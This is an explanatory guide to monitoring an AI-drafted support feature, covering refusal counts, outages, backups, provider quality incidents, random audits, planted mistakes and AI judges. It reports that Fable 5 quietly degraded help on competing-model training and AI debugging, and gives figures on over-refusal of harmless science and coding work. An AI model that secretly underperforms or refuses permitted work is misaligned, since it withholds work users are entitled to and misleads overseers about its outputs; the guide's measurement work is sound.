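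Model refusals are the hardest to count, because the server treats "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" as a finished answer. The operator has to search the text for such sentences or wait for reviewers to discard the drafts.

Filters also check more than the customer's message. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the checks cover everything the model reads, including files and search results. If somebody adds an article about drain cleaner to the support feature's sources, blocks might suddenly rise even though customers' questions haven't changed. Some filters also record what they let through. Azure's filter blocks content it rates as medium or high severity and lets low-severity content pass with an annotation. A rise in these annotations could be an early warning of misuse.

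In Anthropic's own apps, a rerouted answer comes with a notice and the name of the model that wrote it. The conversation then stays on the weaker model until the user switches back, so one block can affect many later answers. Developers who use the API (the interface through which software calls the model) get only the refusal unless they set up a fallback.

For a short time, Anthropic rerouted or degraded some requests without notifying users. When it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the model gave worse help with tasks such as training competing language models or debugging AI code. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* reports that the documentation didn't disclose this and that researchers discovered it themselves. At the time, affected customers could detect this only from the quality of the answers. Anthropic apologised and, according to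 Mint's *Anthropic apologises for hidden safeguards in Mythos-based Fable 5 model*, promised that flagged requests would visibly fall back to the older Claude Opus 4.8 and that the API would return a reason for each refusal.

### What a falling block rate means

Suppose 10,000 requests include 100 harmful ones. A filter catches 90% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the rest, so it makes about 140 blocks, roughly a third of them mistaken. The next month, the filter is the same but only 20 of 10,000 requests are harmful. Blocks fall by half, and nearly three quarters of them are mistaken. In the third month, 100 requests are harmful again, but a faulty update makes the filter catch only 18% of them, so the number of blocks is about the same as in the second month.

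| | First month | Fewer harmful requests | Faulty filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 100 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmful requests blocked | 90 | 18 | 18 |
| Harmless requests blocked | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| All blocks | 140 | 68 | 68 |
| Share of blocks that were mistaken | 35% | 73% | 73% |
| Harmful requests let through | 10 | 2 | 82 |

In the second month, the filter still wrongly blocks 0.5% of harmless requests. Mistakes make up a larger share of its blocks only because there are fewer harmful requests to catch, but a manager who reads the blocked requests may think the filter has become less accurate and loosen it. Reading them wouldn't reveal the faulty update either, because the second and third months have the same number of blocks and the same mix. The two months differ in the requests that passed, which few people check.

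A sudden rise in blocks can come from an attack, a stricter filter or a new topic among ordinary customers. Counting accounts as well as requests helps, because one persistent person can cause hundreds of blocks.

### How often filters block harmless requests

Much of the recent evidence on wrongful refusals comes from Fable 5, because Anthropic launched it with unusually strict filters. In its developer guide, Anthropic calls the filters "deliberately conservative" and says that harmless technical work sometimes triggers them. Kilo, a software vendor, reports that Anthropic said at launch that fewer than 5% of sessions had a fallback. This production figure combines justified and mistaken blocks. It also counts a session with one fallback in 50 requests the same as a session whose only request was blocked.

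Benchmarks separate the two better because the people who run them mean no harm, so every refusal affects a legitimate user. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, collects results from several testers. Artificial Analysis recorded fallbacks on about 8% of the tasks in its index, mostly science questions. The model refused about 35% of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, which tests long tasks. Vals AI found that it refused nearly all questions on biology and cybersecurity.

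The average can hide how concentrated these refusals are. Vals AI scored the model once with Opus 4.8 answering the refused questions and once with every refusal counted as a failure. The score on its overall index barely changed, from 75.14% to 74.92%, but the score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56%. The model must have refused at least 37% of the GPQA Diamond questions, since the drop comes only from refused questions that Opus 4.8 answered correctly. Block rates could therefore differ widely between businesses that use the same model and filter, such as a shoe shop and a pharmacy.

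Some of these refusals were intended. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked because it feared someone might use the model to develop a biological weapon. It knew this would affect many legitimate users. In August 2026 it announced a retrained filter that had reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in testing. If the new filter let through only harmless questions, about 85% of the earlier biology fallbacks were unnecessary by Anthropic's revised standard. Anthropic says it verified that the filter still generally triggers on harmful requests and on research that could be used for good or harm. However, it doesn't say how many of these the filter misses, so the 85% figure doesn't show whether the change increased the risk of misuse.

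A filter can also become stricter overnight. Fable 5 was offline for part of June 2026 by order of the US government and returned on 1 July with a new classifier, which Anthropic said would flag harmless requests more often in routine coding and debugging. Kilo had tested the original version and ran the same tests again on 4 July. Production block rates are hard to interpret mainly because they also change when users ask for different things. Repeating a fixed set of requests rules out that explanation for a large change in the number of fallbacks.

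### Failed calls and retries

Provider errors have several causes, and each calls for a different response. A rate-limit error means the operator has sent more calls or text than the provider allows in a given period, so the operator should check its own traffic first. A timeout means the operator's software stopped waiting, perhaps after 30 seconds. The provider may have finished the answer a second later and logged a success, so the operator and the provider can report different error rates for the same calls. A server fault is a failure on the provider's side, often from overload.

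Two other kinds of failure can look like successes. An output may be cut off when it reaches a length limit, and the stop reason is then the only sign of trouble. A malformed output arrives in full, but the software can't read it, for example because a list of order numbers is missing a bracket. The provider has no reason to record this as an error, so the operator's software has to check the format.

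Most software repeats a failed call automatically. If 5% of calls fail independently and the software makes up to three attempts, 500 of 10,000 requests fail on the first attempt, 25 fail twice and only about one fails all three times. Users therefore see an error in 0.0125% of requests, though some wait longer for an answer. If the failure rate per call rises to 20%, about 80 requests fail all three times, so a fourfold rise in failed calls produces a 64-fold rise in the errors users see. An operator who counts only final failures would miss most of the build-up, so failed first attempts are worth counting too.

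Real failures are rarely independent, because consecutive calls depend on the same servers, network and login system. Suppose the provider is unavailable 5% of the time and works perfectly otherwise. First attempts still fail 5% of the time, but retries a few seconds later fail too, so users see an error in 5% of requests, 400 times as many as if failures were independent. Retries can also prolong an outage, since three attempts per request can triple the traffic to already overloaded servers.

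An outage at Anthropic on 29 September 2026 affected its chat app, API and Claude Code. According to NDTV Profit's *Claude Outage*, the company began investigating at 14:21 UTC and had applied a first fix by 14:41, and retrying worked in some cases. Error rates fell substantially, but Digital Trends' *Anthropic’s Claude is having a major breakdown today* describes a second fault that stopped people from signing in or starting new chats. Anthropic reported all services restored by 15:30. People who can't sign in make no calls to the model, so this second fault could leave an operator's error rate at zero while nobody could use the feature.

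### Backup models

When retries fail, the software can send the request to a backup model. This removes the error from the count but may lower the quality of the answers. Suppose the main model is unavailable for 500 of 10,000 requests. The main model gets 4% of its drafts wrong, and the backup gets 10% wrong.

| | No backup | Backup model |
|---|---|---|
| Requests without a draft | 500 | 0 |
| Wrong drafts | 380 | 430 |
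| Correct drafts | 9,120 | 9,570 |

The backup may well be worth having, because it supplies 450 correct drafts that staff would otherwise have had to write. But a dashboard of provider errors would show the drop from 500 to zero without showing the 50 additional wrong drafts. Reviewers who see an empty box know they have to write the reply, but they may trust a draft from the backup as much as any other. The operator should therefore calculate approval and correction rates separately for each model.

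Agents' Last Exam reports that Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed without rerouting. When a safety block moved a task from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8, the pass rate was 17.6%. Opus 4.8 used by itself passed 15.8%. These figures come from different sets of tasks, so part of the differences may reflect how hard the tasks were.

A backup AI provider may fail at the same time as the main one. On 3 September 2026, users reported problems with ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini within a few hours. Gândul's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini și Grok au avut probleme* gives figures from Downdetector, a site that collects users' reports of outages. In the United States, reports peaked at nearly 38,000 for ChatGPT, about 1,400 each for Claude and Grok, and 435 for Gemini. These counts can't show which service was worst affected, because ChatGPT has many more users. The Gemini reports alone also don't prove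 that Gemini failed.

The AI Downside's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Went Down at the Same Time* (2026) notes that none of the companies gave a clear cause. The services may share some cloud infrastructure, or people may have left one failing service and overloaded the next. Two providers that are each unavailable 1% of the time are both down 0.01% of the time if their failures are independent, but 1% of the time if they always fail together, in which case the second provider adds no protection. Anthropic's smaller Sonnet model kept working that day while Opus returned errors, so another model from the same company can sometimes be the better backup.

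### Three faults behind successful calls

Provider status pages don't always make clear whether calls are failing or answers are getting worse. Anthropic's 27 November notice, *Degraded performance for Claude Fable 5.2* (2026), was about a rise in failed requests. A month earlier, OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026) at first listed the affected services without describing the problem. OpenAI also warns that its availability figures combine all models, customer tiers and types of error, so an individual customer's experience may differ.

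The best-documented decline in answer quality took place at Anthropic in August and September 2025. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces it to three overlapping faults in the systems that run the company's models. Requests still received answers, so counting failed calls would not have revealed the problem.

The first fault began on 5 August. Anthropic was preparing servers for a version of Claude Sonnet 4 that could read much longer texts, and some ordinary requests went to those servers by mistake. At first this affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company distributed traffic increased the number, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during this period had at least one message misrouted, a higher share than for requests because each person sends many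 messages. Follow-up messages also tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users had a much worse experience than average.

The second fault came from a configuration error on 25 August. On some servers, the error occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. A user who asked a question in English might see Thai characters in the middle of the answer, and generated code might contain obvious syntax errors. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

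The third fault went back to a problem that Anthropic had worked around in December 2024. Some of its chips handled the same probabilities at two levels of numerical precision, so different steps of the calculation could rank different tokens as the most likely, and the most likely token was sometimes dropped from consideration. In late August 2025 Anthropic rewrote this part of the code and removed the workaround, believing it had solved the underlying problem. The removal exposed another bug in a fast, approximate method for finding the most probable tokens, which sometimes returned completely wrong results. The bug depended on unrelated conditions, such as which operations ran before it, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic confirmed the fault in Haiku 3.5 and found user reports consistent with it for Opus 3. It could not reproduce the fault in Sonnet 4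 but reversed the change there as a precaution.

Anthropic normally tests changes with benchmarks and spot checks, and releases them to a small group first. It says its evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. The first fault might have had little effect on a benchmark in early August. Suppose the model usually gets 800 of a test's 1,000 questions right. If 0.8% of the questions went to the wrong servers and half of those answers failed as a result, the score would fall by about four questions, while chance alone often moves it by a dozen. A test run on separate servers would not detect the routing fault at all. Anthropic has since said that it will run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

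The support team's correction rate would not have been a much better signal. Even if every misrouted draft (0.8% of the total) were wrong, reviewers as attentive as those in week A would make at most 47 more changes among 10,000 drafts, which is within the normal weekly variation. The effect could have been visible in the worst hour, when changes among 250 drafts would have risen from about 14 to 37, but only to an operator who looked at hourly figures.

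Users noticed the problem first, and their complaints showed that something was wrong well before they helped identify the cause. The complaints began in early August, when Anthropic found them hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback. By late August they were frequent and persistent enough for the company to open an investigation. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but engineers did not immediately connect this with that day's traffic change, because each fault produced different symptoms on different platforms. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, especially if users had not submitted them as feedback.

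The effects also depended on which platform a customer used to reach the model. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's, and the other two faults didn't affect either platform. Two companies using the same model in the same week could therefore have reached different conclusions about whether it had got worse.

### Later cases at Anthropic and OpenAI

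A similar episode followed in spring 2026, caused by changes to Anthropic's products rather than its servers. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* again lists three causes.

| Change | Date | Effect | Reversed or fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March | Faster but less capable answers | 7 April |
| Deletion of old reasoning after an idle hour | 26 March | A bug repeated the deletion on every turn, so Claude became forgetful and repetitive | 10 April |
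| Instruction to write shorter text | 16 April | Worse code | 20 April |

The first change was a deliberate choice to accept slightly lower performance on internal tests in return for much shorter waits, but users disagreed with it. The deletion bug got through human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated changes had hidden it in most of the sessions where engineers tried to reproduce it. The instruction to write less caused no visible decline in several weeks of testing, but a broader set of evaluations later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation.

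One of these faults, the deletion bug, probably did affect a number that users could see. Anthropic believes it also stopped the system from reusing stored text, which would explain complaints that usage limits were running out faster than expected. An operator who pays by the amount of text can therefore treat an unexplained rise in cost per request as a reason to check quality.

Anthropic says it could find and fix the problems because users sent feedback or posted reproducible examples. But the process was slow and strained relations with customers. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes how symptoms varied with the time and the features people used, and Fortune (2026) reports that some users felt "gaslit" by the company's response. According to VibeCodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse*, one customer, Stella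 Laurenzo, analysed 234,760 actions from 6,852 sessions in her own records and argued on 2 April that the tool had declined in February. The earliest change in Anthropic's report dates from 4 March, so it can't explain a decline in February. Either there was another cause, or her team's work or way of measuring had changed.

In October 2025, OpenAI investigated complaints about Codex, its coding assistant. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that neither the Codex team's own use of the product nor its main product metrics had shown a problem. The team added a feedback tool that linked each complaint to the exact hardware involved, and tested each type of hardware separately. It found several small faults and no single large one. Some older machines performed slightly worse, and a bug that made the model switch languages mid-sentence had affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

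Some of the decline came from how people used Codex. When a conversation gets too long, the software replaces it with a summary, and tests confirmed that accuracy falls with each summary in a session. A growing share of sessions included these summaries, so average quality could decline even if the model stayed the same. Complaints are a good reason to investigate, but they aren't enough to show that the provider has broken something.

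Such faults can last from days to months. Editor J's blog post *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7* reports that OpenAI's Codex lead acknowledged two bugs in May 2026 after they had degraded answers for about 48 hours. An earlier fault lasted more than three months and persisted after the October investigation. Fitch's *Ghost in the Codex Machine* dates it to a release on 1 October 2025, which changed the settings that Codex passed to other programs on the user's computer. The fault produced no obvious error message and occurred only in the public version and on certain setups. Fitch, a user, reported the cause on 8 January 2026, and a fix followed the next day.

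## Measuring errors with random audits and planted mistakes

Users took months to trace some of those faults, and customers who receive a wrong refund date may never report it. An operator can instead look for errors directly, by having experts check a random sample of finished drafts or by planting known mistakes among the drafts and counting how many the reviewers catch. An operator can tell weeks B and C apart with either method, although the support team approved 98.6% of 10,000 drafts in each. In week B, 8% of the drafts were wrong and reviewers read a fifth of them. In week C, 1% were wrong and reviewers read four fifths.

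### Random audits of approved drafts

In a random audit, experts independently check outputs chosen at random, including approved ones. Suppose they check 400 approved drafts from each week. In week B, 680 of the 9,862 approved drafts are wrong, so the experts should find about 28 errors, or 7%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4.5% to 9.5%. In week C, they should find about 2, or 0.5%, with an interval of roughly 0.1% to 1.8%. The intervals don't overlap, so 400 checks a week are enough to show that the weeks differed.

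Across all approved drafts, these intervals correspond to 440 to 940 missed errors in week B and 6 to 180 in week C. The audit therefore shows that few errors got through in week C, but gives only a rough estimate of the number.

About one in five such audits of week C would find no errors. By the rule of three, if n random checks find no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 3/n at 95% confidence. The rule comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for p, the error rate at which only one sample in 20 would be clean. After 300 clean checks, the rate could be as high as about 1%, or roughly 100 wrong replies a week. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes 3,000 clean checks.

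An audit also makes the change rate easier to interpret. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI systems that build and test software, recommends comparing how often reviewers override a machine with the machine's measured error rate. If 8% of week B's drafts were wrong but reviewers changed only 1.4%, they can't have caught more than about a sixth of the errors. The comparison is less useful in week C, when reviewers changed more drafts than were wrong.

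The experts should not see the reviewer's decision, since they might defer to it. The sample should also include the original versions of some drafts that the reviewer changed, because experts who know that every draft was approved already know the decision. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), which proposes similar audits for AI companies' research work, suggests recording what kind of human review each output had, how severe each defect was and when it was found. If more defects are found after review than during it, either the review has become weaker or the defects have become harder to see.

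### Checking risky drafts more often

A simple random sample contains few of the drafts that could do the most harm. Suppose 1,000 of week B's approved drafts promise a customer money and the other 8,862 are routine. A random sample of 400 would include only about 41 that promise money. The operator could instead check 200 of each kind.

| | Drafts that promise money | Routine drafts |
|---|---|---|
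| Approved | 1,000 | 8,862 |
| Audited | 200 | 200 |
| Errors found | 40 | 11 |
| Drafts that each audited one represents | 5 | 44.3 |
| Estimated errors | 200 | 487 |

The experts find 51 errors in 400 drafts, or 13%, almost twice the true rate. To correct this, the operator weights each draft by the inverse of its probability of being selected. A draft that promises money had a one-in-five chance of being selected, so it counts five times. The weighted total is 687 errors, or 7% of all drafts.

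The larger sample narrows the margin of error for drafts that promise money from about 12 percentage points to 6. The overall rate becomes slightly less certain, with a margin of 2.9 points instead of 2.5, because every error in a routine draft now counts as 44. The same correction works if the operator checks a larger share of drafts that have low confidence scores or come from new reviewers. But every draft must have some known chance of selection, because an operator who never checked routine drafts would learn nothing about the largest group of errors.

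### Planting known mistakes

Now suppose the operator adds 100 drafts with known mistakes to each week's queue. Reviewers should catch about 15 in week B and 60 in week C. If the planted mistakes are as hard to catch as genuine ones, these shares estimate the detection rate. An expert who reads the changed drafts finds that reviewers also caught 120 genuine errors in week B and 60 in week C. Dividing the genuine errors by the detection rate gives the total:

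120 / 0.15 = 800 errors in week B

60 / 0.60 = 100 errors in week C

Subtracting the errors that reviewers caught leaves an estimated 680 missed errors in week B and 40 in week C, but these estimates are imprecise. If reviewers catch 15 of 100 plants, as in week B, the true detection rate could be from about 9% to 23%, so the week's total errors could be from 520 to 1,300. For week C, the range is 87 to 120. The method is least precise when reviewers catch few errors, but it still shows a large difference between the weeks.

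*To Err Is Human* (2025) combines the same two steps to test an AI tool that looks for mistakes in scientific papers. People checked all 316 problems the tool had flagged in one set of papers to see how many were real. Separately, the researchers planted 90 mistakes in 15 copies of papers and counted how many the tool found. They could not count unknown mistakes already in those papers. In a support queue, unknown mistakes cause a further problem because a reviewer may edit a draft to fix one of them and miss the planted mistake. The operator should plant mistakes only in drafts that an expert has found correct, and count a catch only if the planted mistake is gone from the final text.

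Where planted mistakes enter the system also affects what they measure. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes that AI companies report the share of deliberately seeded flaws that get past both their AI monitors and their human reviewers. In the support example, a confidence threshold that flags 51% of errors and reviewers who catch 80% of flagged errors would together catch 41% of all errors. Mistakes added directly to the review queue would measure only the reviewers' 80% catch rate. To measure the combined 41% rate, the operator has to add them before the confidence check.

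### Fictional threats at airports

Airports plant errors on a much larger scale. A technique called threat image projection inserts a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife into the image of a real passenger's bag. When the screener reports a threat, the system immediately shows whether it was planted. If it was, the screener examines the bag again with the planted image removed.

*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.2 million fictional threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The system aimed to insert one into 2.9% of bags. The researchers measured the reliability of screeners' scores, the share of the variation between screeners that reflects real differences rather than chance. About 100 planted threats per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, enough to compare groups. The researchers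 recommend at least 0.8 for decisions about individuals, such as compulsory training. Reaching 0.9 took 357 planted threats per screener in the first half-year and 728 in the last, more than any screener saw.

The required number rose because most screeners eventually scored highly, which left smaller differences between them to measure. They may have become better at the job or just learned to recognise the stored images. Buser and colleagues couldn't separate the two explanations. A support team whose detection rate rises on the same set of planted mistakes would face the same question.

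The airport also ran covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Across nearly 1,200 of these tests, screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on the plants had almost 50% higher odds of catching the real item. But screeners caught 79% of the real items, a smaller share than they caught of the plants. Plants are therefore better for comparing people or periods than for estimating how many real threats get through.

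A modest difference between the catch rates for planted and real errors can greatly distort the estimate of missed errors. Suppose reviewers catch 790 of 1,000 real errors (79%) but 88% of the planted ones. Dividing 790 by 0.88 gives an estimated total of 898 errors, which is about a tenth too low, but the estimate of missed errors is 108 instead of 210.

One reason for such a gap is that some planted threats look artificial, such as a bomb lying at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, had 83 screeners examine 600 images with fictional threats. About one in six had a badly aligned threat, which made it easier to catch. This share is corrected for the researchers' deliberate choice to take a quarter of the images from threats that screeners had missed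 at work. According to their model, the overall miss rate at the airport would have risen only from 11.7% to 12.8% without this flaw.

Covert tests can also mislead if the people being tested know about them. According to *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) hired a contractor to repeat its covert tests at 40 airports. Screeners did worse than in earlier tests by local staff, so the earlier pass rates had probably been too high. Officials at seven of ten airports that GAO contacted had trouble finding testers whom the screeners wouldn't recognise. The gap narrowed during a further six months of tests, after the TSA had discussed the results with local managers.

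GAO also found that nearly 14% of airports had reported no results from fictional threats in 2013, partly because software problems had forced some airports to switch the system off. The agency had no process for identifying airports with missing results, though GAO later recorded that this had been fixed. An operator should likewise check that planted mistakes are still reaching the queue before treating a lack of recorded misses as a good sign.

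### When a planted error is a fair test

Planted mistakes must resemble real errors in difficulty and kind. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tested AI systems on scientific papers with planted errors, and most systems found a larger share of the blatant errors than of the subtle ones. One system, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, found about half of the numerical, mathematical and general errors in astrophysics papers but only 9% of the citation errors. Its overall score was 41%. With the same abilities, it would score about 47% if a tenth of the planted errors were citation errors and about 30% if half were. An operator can make planted mistakes more realistic by copying the errors found in a random audit, in the same proportions.

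A plant must also never reach a customer. If a reviewer approves one, the software has to block it and prompt the reviewer for a decision on the genuine draft, much as the airport system prompts a second look at the bag. Plants should also stay out of the approval rate, the training data and any collection of past replies that the feature uses to write new ones.

Planting mistakes can also change the detection rate it is meant to measure. The first experiment by Becker and colleagues added 50 planted targets to 25 genuine ones, tripling the number of targets in the block. In their fourth experiment, students found 74.4% of the genuine targets with plants and 68.7% without them. Without feedback on the plants, detection improved only for the letter planted most often.

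This makes customers slightly safer but can mislead an operator who plants mistakes for one week each quarter and applies the result to the other twelve. Planting mistakes all year avoids the problem because every week is then measured. The risk is greatest for accurate features. In week B, 100 plants would raise the number of wrong drafts in the queue from 800 to 900, while in week C they would double it from 100 to 200. Spreading the 100 plants over several months would disturb week C's reviewers less, but the result would take longer.

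### Decision time, second opinions and later outcomes

Some checks take less work but are weaker. For example, the software can record how long a draft was on screen before the reviewer approved it. Someone who approves a 150-word reply after two seconds hasn't read it, but a five-minute delay doesn't prove that the reviewer was reading. Decision times can therefore put an upper limit on the share of drafts that reviewers read. If four fifths of week B's approvals took less than three seconds, reviewers read at most about a fifth of the drafts they approved that week. Decision times don't show how many errors reviewers noticed while reading.

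*Builder, Defender, Breaker* suggests comparing the median review time with the time allowed for each decision, which should be longer than a competent reviewer needs. Operators should also look at the spread of times, because an average can hide two different habits. In Lijo's test, the AI reviewer's average checking rose gradually as the stated error rate increased, but in almost every review it checked either nothing or everything. Similarly, an average of 20 seconds could mean a person skips half the drafts and spends 40 seconds on each of the others.

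Reviewers can put real effort into the wrong checks. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study in which 36 people supervised a coding agent. They felt confident but missed defects that caused no visible failure, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that could reveal a particular fault.

High agreement between two reviewers is less reassuring than it sounds when approvals are very common. If two people each change a random 1.4% of drafts without reading any, they will agree on 97% of them. Comparing which errors each reviewer catches is a better use of a second reviewer. Suppose each independently catches 120 of week B's errors, with 18 errors in common. Multiplying 120 by 120 and dividing by 18 gives 800, the correct total.

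If both reviewers tend to notice the same obvious errors, the overlap grows and the estimated total shrinks. With 60 errors in common, the estimate would be only 240. The calculation also requires that the second reviewer doesn't see the first one's decision. Evidence is mixed on whether a second reader reduces misses when errors are rare. Becker and colleagues cite one study that found an improvement and another that didn't.

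Later outcomes, such as reopened tickets, don't depend on what reviewers noticed. Suppose customers reopen 20% of tickets that received a wrong reply and 3% of the others. With the missed errors as above and all other replies correct, week B would produce about 416 reopened tickets and week C about 307, a difference too large to be due to chance. But if a delivery delay raised the 3% to 4%, week C would have about 406, almost as many as week B. Reading a random sample of reopened tickets would show whether customers were complaining about delivery or about wrong replies. It would still miss mistakes in the customer's favour, such as a refund that is too large.

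### An AI judge with a human correction

An AI judge is a language model that grades another model's outputs. It can read all 9,862 approved drafts from week B at little cost, but its own errors affect the result. If it flags 12% of the drafts when only 7% are wrong, grading more drafts won't correct the estimate. It will only narrow the 95% interval, which already runs from 11.4% to 12.6% and excludes the true rate.

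Prediction-powered inference corrects this with a smaller random sample that experts have also labelled. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the formula, which for error rates amounts to:

corrected rate = judge's rate on all drafts − average of (judge's label − expert's label) on the shared sample

A label is 1 for a wrong draft and 0 for a correct one. The average difference estimates how much too high or too low the judge's rate is. The table applies the formula to two judges and the 400 drafts from the random audit, in which experts found 28 errors.

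| | Good judge | Poor judge |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts flagged among the 400 | 34 | 48 |
| Flagged drafts that were wrong | 25 | 22 |
| Wrong drafts not flagged | 3 | 6 |
| Share of all approved drafts flagged | 8.5% | 12% |
| Correction | −1.5 points | −5 points |
| Corrected rate | 7% | 7% |
| Margin of error | ±1.8 points | ±2.8 points |

The experts alone had a margin of ±2.5 points. The good judge therefore gives the same precision as about 800 expert checks. The poor judge makes the estimate less precise than using the experts alone, but newer versions of the method avoid most of this loss of precision by giving a poor judge less weight.

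*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) recommends using a judge only if the square of its correlation with human labels is at least 0.4, and advises against using any judge below 0.2. The good judge in the table reaches about 0.63 and the poor one 0.32. Arawjo also warns that high agreement with people doesn't justify using a judge's raw scores. In his simulations, for many measures of agreement, the risk of a false finding was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". His software requires at least 15 human labels, but measuring rare errors takes many more. A random sample of 15 of week C's approved drafts would contain no errors 94% of the time.

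The examples in the judge's instructions can also bias it. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026), a judge given mostly accepted answers as examples accepted far more answers than people did. This inflated measured accuracy by up to 26.8 percentage points, whereas examples skewed equally towards rejected answers had no such effect. The result comes from one judge assessing one model, but it is still a reason not to take examples at random from an approval log, where 98.6% of the drafts would have been approved. Balanced examples removed the inflation, but the judge's verdicts on individual answers remained unreliable.

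The human labels also need to be recent, or the correction will miss policy changes that the judge doesn't know about.

### Cost, fallible auditors and staff

At five minutes each, 400 expert checks take 33 hours. The number of checks needed for a given margin of error barely depends on the number of drafts, so an audit is manageable for a company with a million drafts a week but a heavy burden for a team with 200. A small team could collect its sample over several months, but it would then notice a decline later. Rao and colleagues report that participants in NIST's workshops named cost as a barrier to monitoring. Participants also mentioned the "streetlight effect", the tendency to search where data are easiest to get. Teams can easily do this with approval rates, because the software already counts them.

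Auditors make mistakes too, and their false alarms distort the measured error rate most when the feature is accurate. Suppose experts recognise 90% of errors but also mark 2% of correct drafts as wrong. In week B they would report about 32 errors in 400 drafts instead of 28, which hardly changes the conclusion. In week C they would report about 9 instead of 2, making the error rate among approved drafts look nearly six times as high as it is. A second expert can recheck those 9 drafts in under an hour. To measure how many errors auditors miss, the operator can plant some in the audit sample too.

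Audits and plants also create records about individual employees. Some airports reward or penalise screeners for their scores on fictional threats, and the European Union requires extra training for screeners who score below a threshold. A support team would have much less evidence for such decisions. If 20 people share 100 plants a week, each sees five. Even if everyone is equally attentive and has a 60% chance of catching each plant, nearly two of the 20 will, on average, catch at most one of their five each week. It would take 20 weeks for everyone to see 100 plants, and at the airport that was only enough to compare groups.

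Reporting results for the whole team avoids most of this unfairness and gives staff less reason to warn each other about plants. Like the airport screeners, staff should know that the operator plants mistakes, but not which drafts contain them. The design also affects customers' privacy, because auditors read their messages. Removing names and order numbers protects that privacy but can remove the details an auditor needs to notice that a draft contains someone else's address.

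### Reading the signals together

A combination of signals usually has fewer possible explanations than a single signal. The checks in the last column can then distinguish between the remaining explanations.

| Pattern | Likely explanations | Check that separates them |
|---|---|---|
| Approval up, decision time down, complaints up | Reviewers check less, or cases have become easier while an unrelated problem causes complaints | Audit approved drafts and read a random sample of complaints |
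| Approval up, decision time unchanged, complaints down | The model has improved, the mix of cases is easier, or customers haven't noticed the errors yet | Audit easy and hard questions separately |
| Approval unchanged, complaints up | Drafts omit something reviewers don't notice, a policy has changed, or the complaints concern something else | Trace complaints back to drafts and audit against the current policy |
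| Approval down, complaints unchanged | Reviewers make more style edits, or the model is worse and reviewers catch the additional errors | Have an expert count genuine errors among the changed drafts |
| Low-confidence frequency down after a model update | The model is more accurate, or its scores are higher but its errors aren't rarer | Audit high-confidence drafts from before and after the update |
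| Safety blocks down, other signals unchanged | There are fewer harmful requests, or the filter misses more of them | Run a fixed set of harmful and harmless test requests through the filter |
| Provider errors down, correction rate up | A backup model answers when the main one fails, or two unrelated changes coincided | Compare correction and audit results by the model that answered |
| Detection of plants up, audited error rate among approved drafts unchanged | Reviewers recognise the plants, or they catch more errors while the model makes more | Plant new mistakes copied from recent audits, and audit drafts before review |
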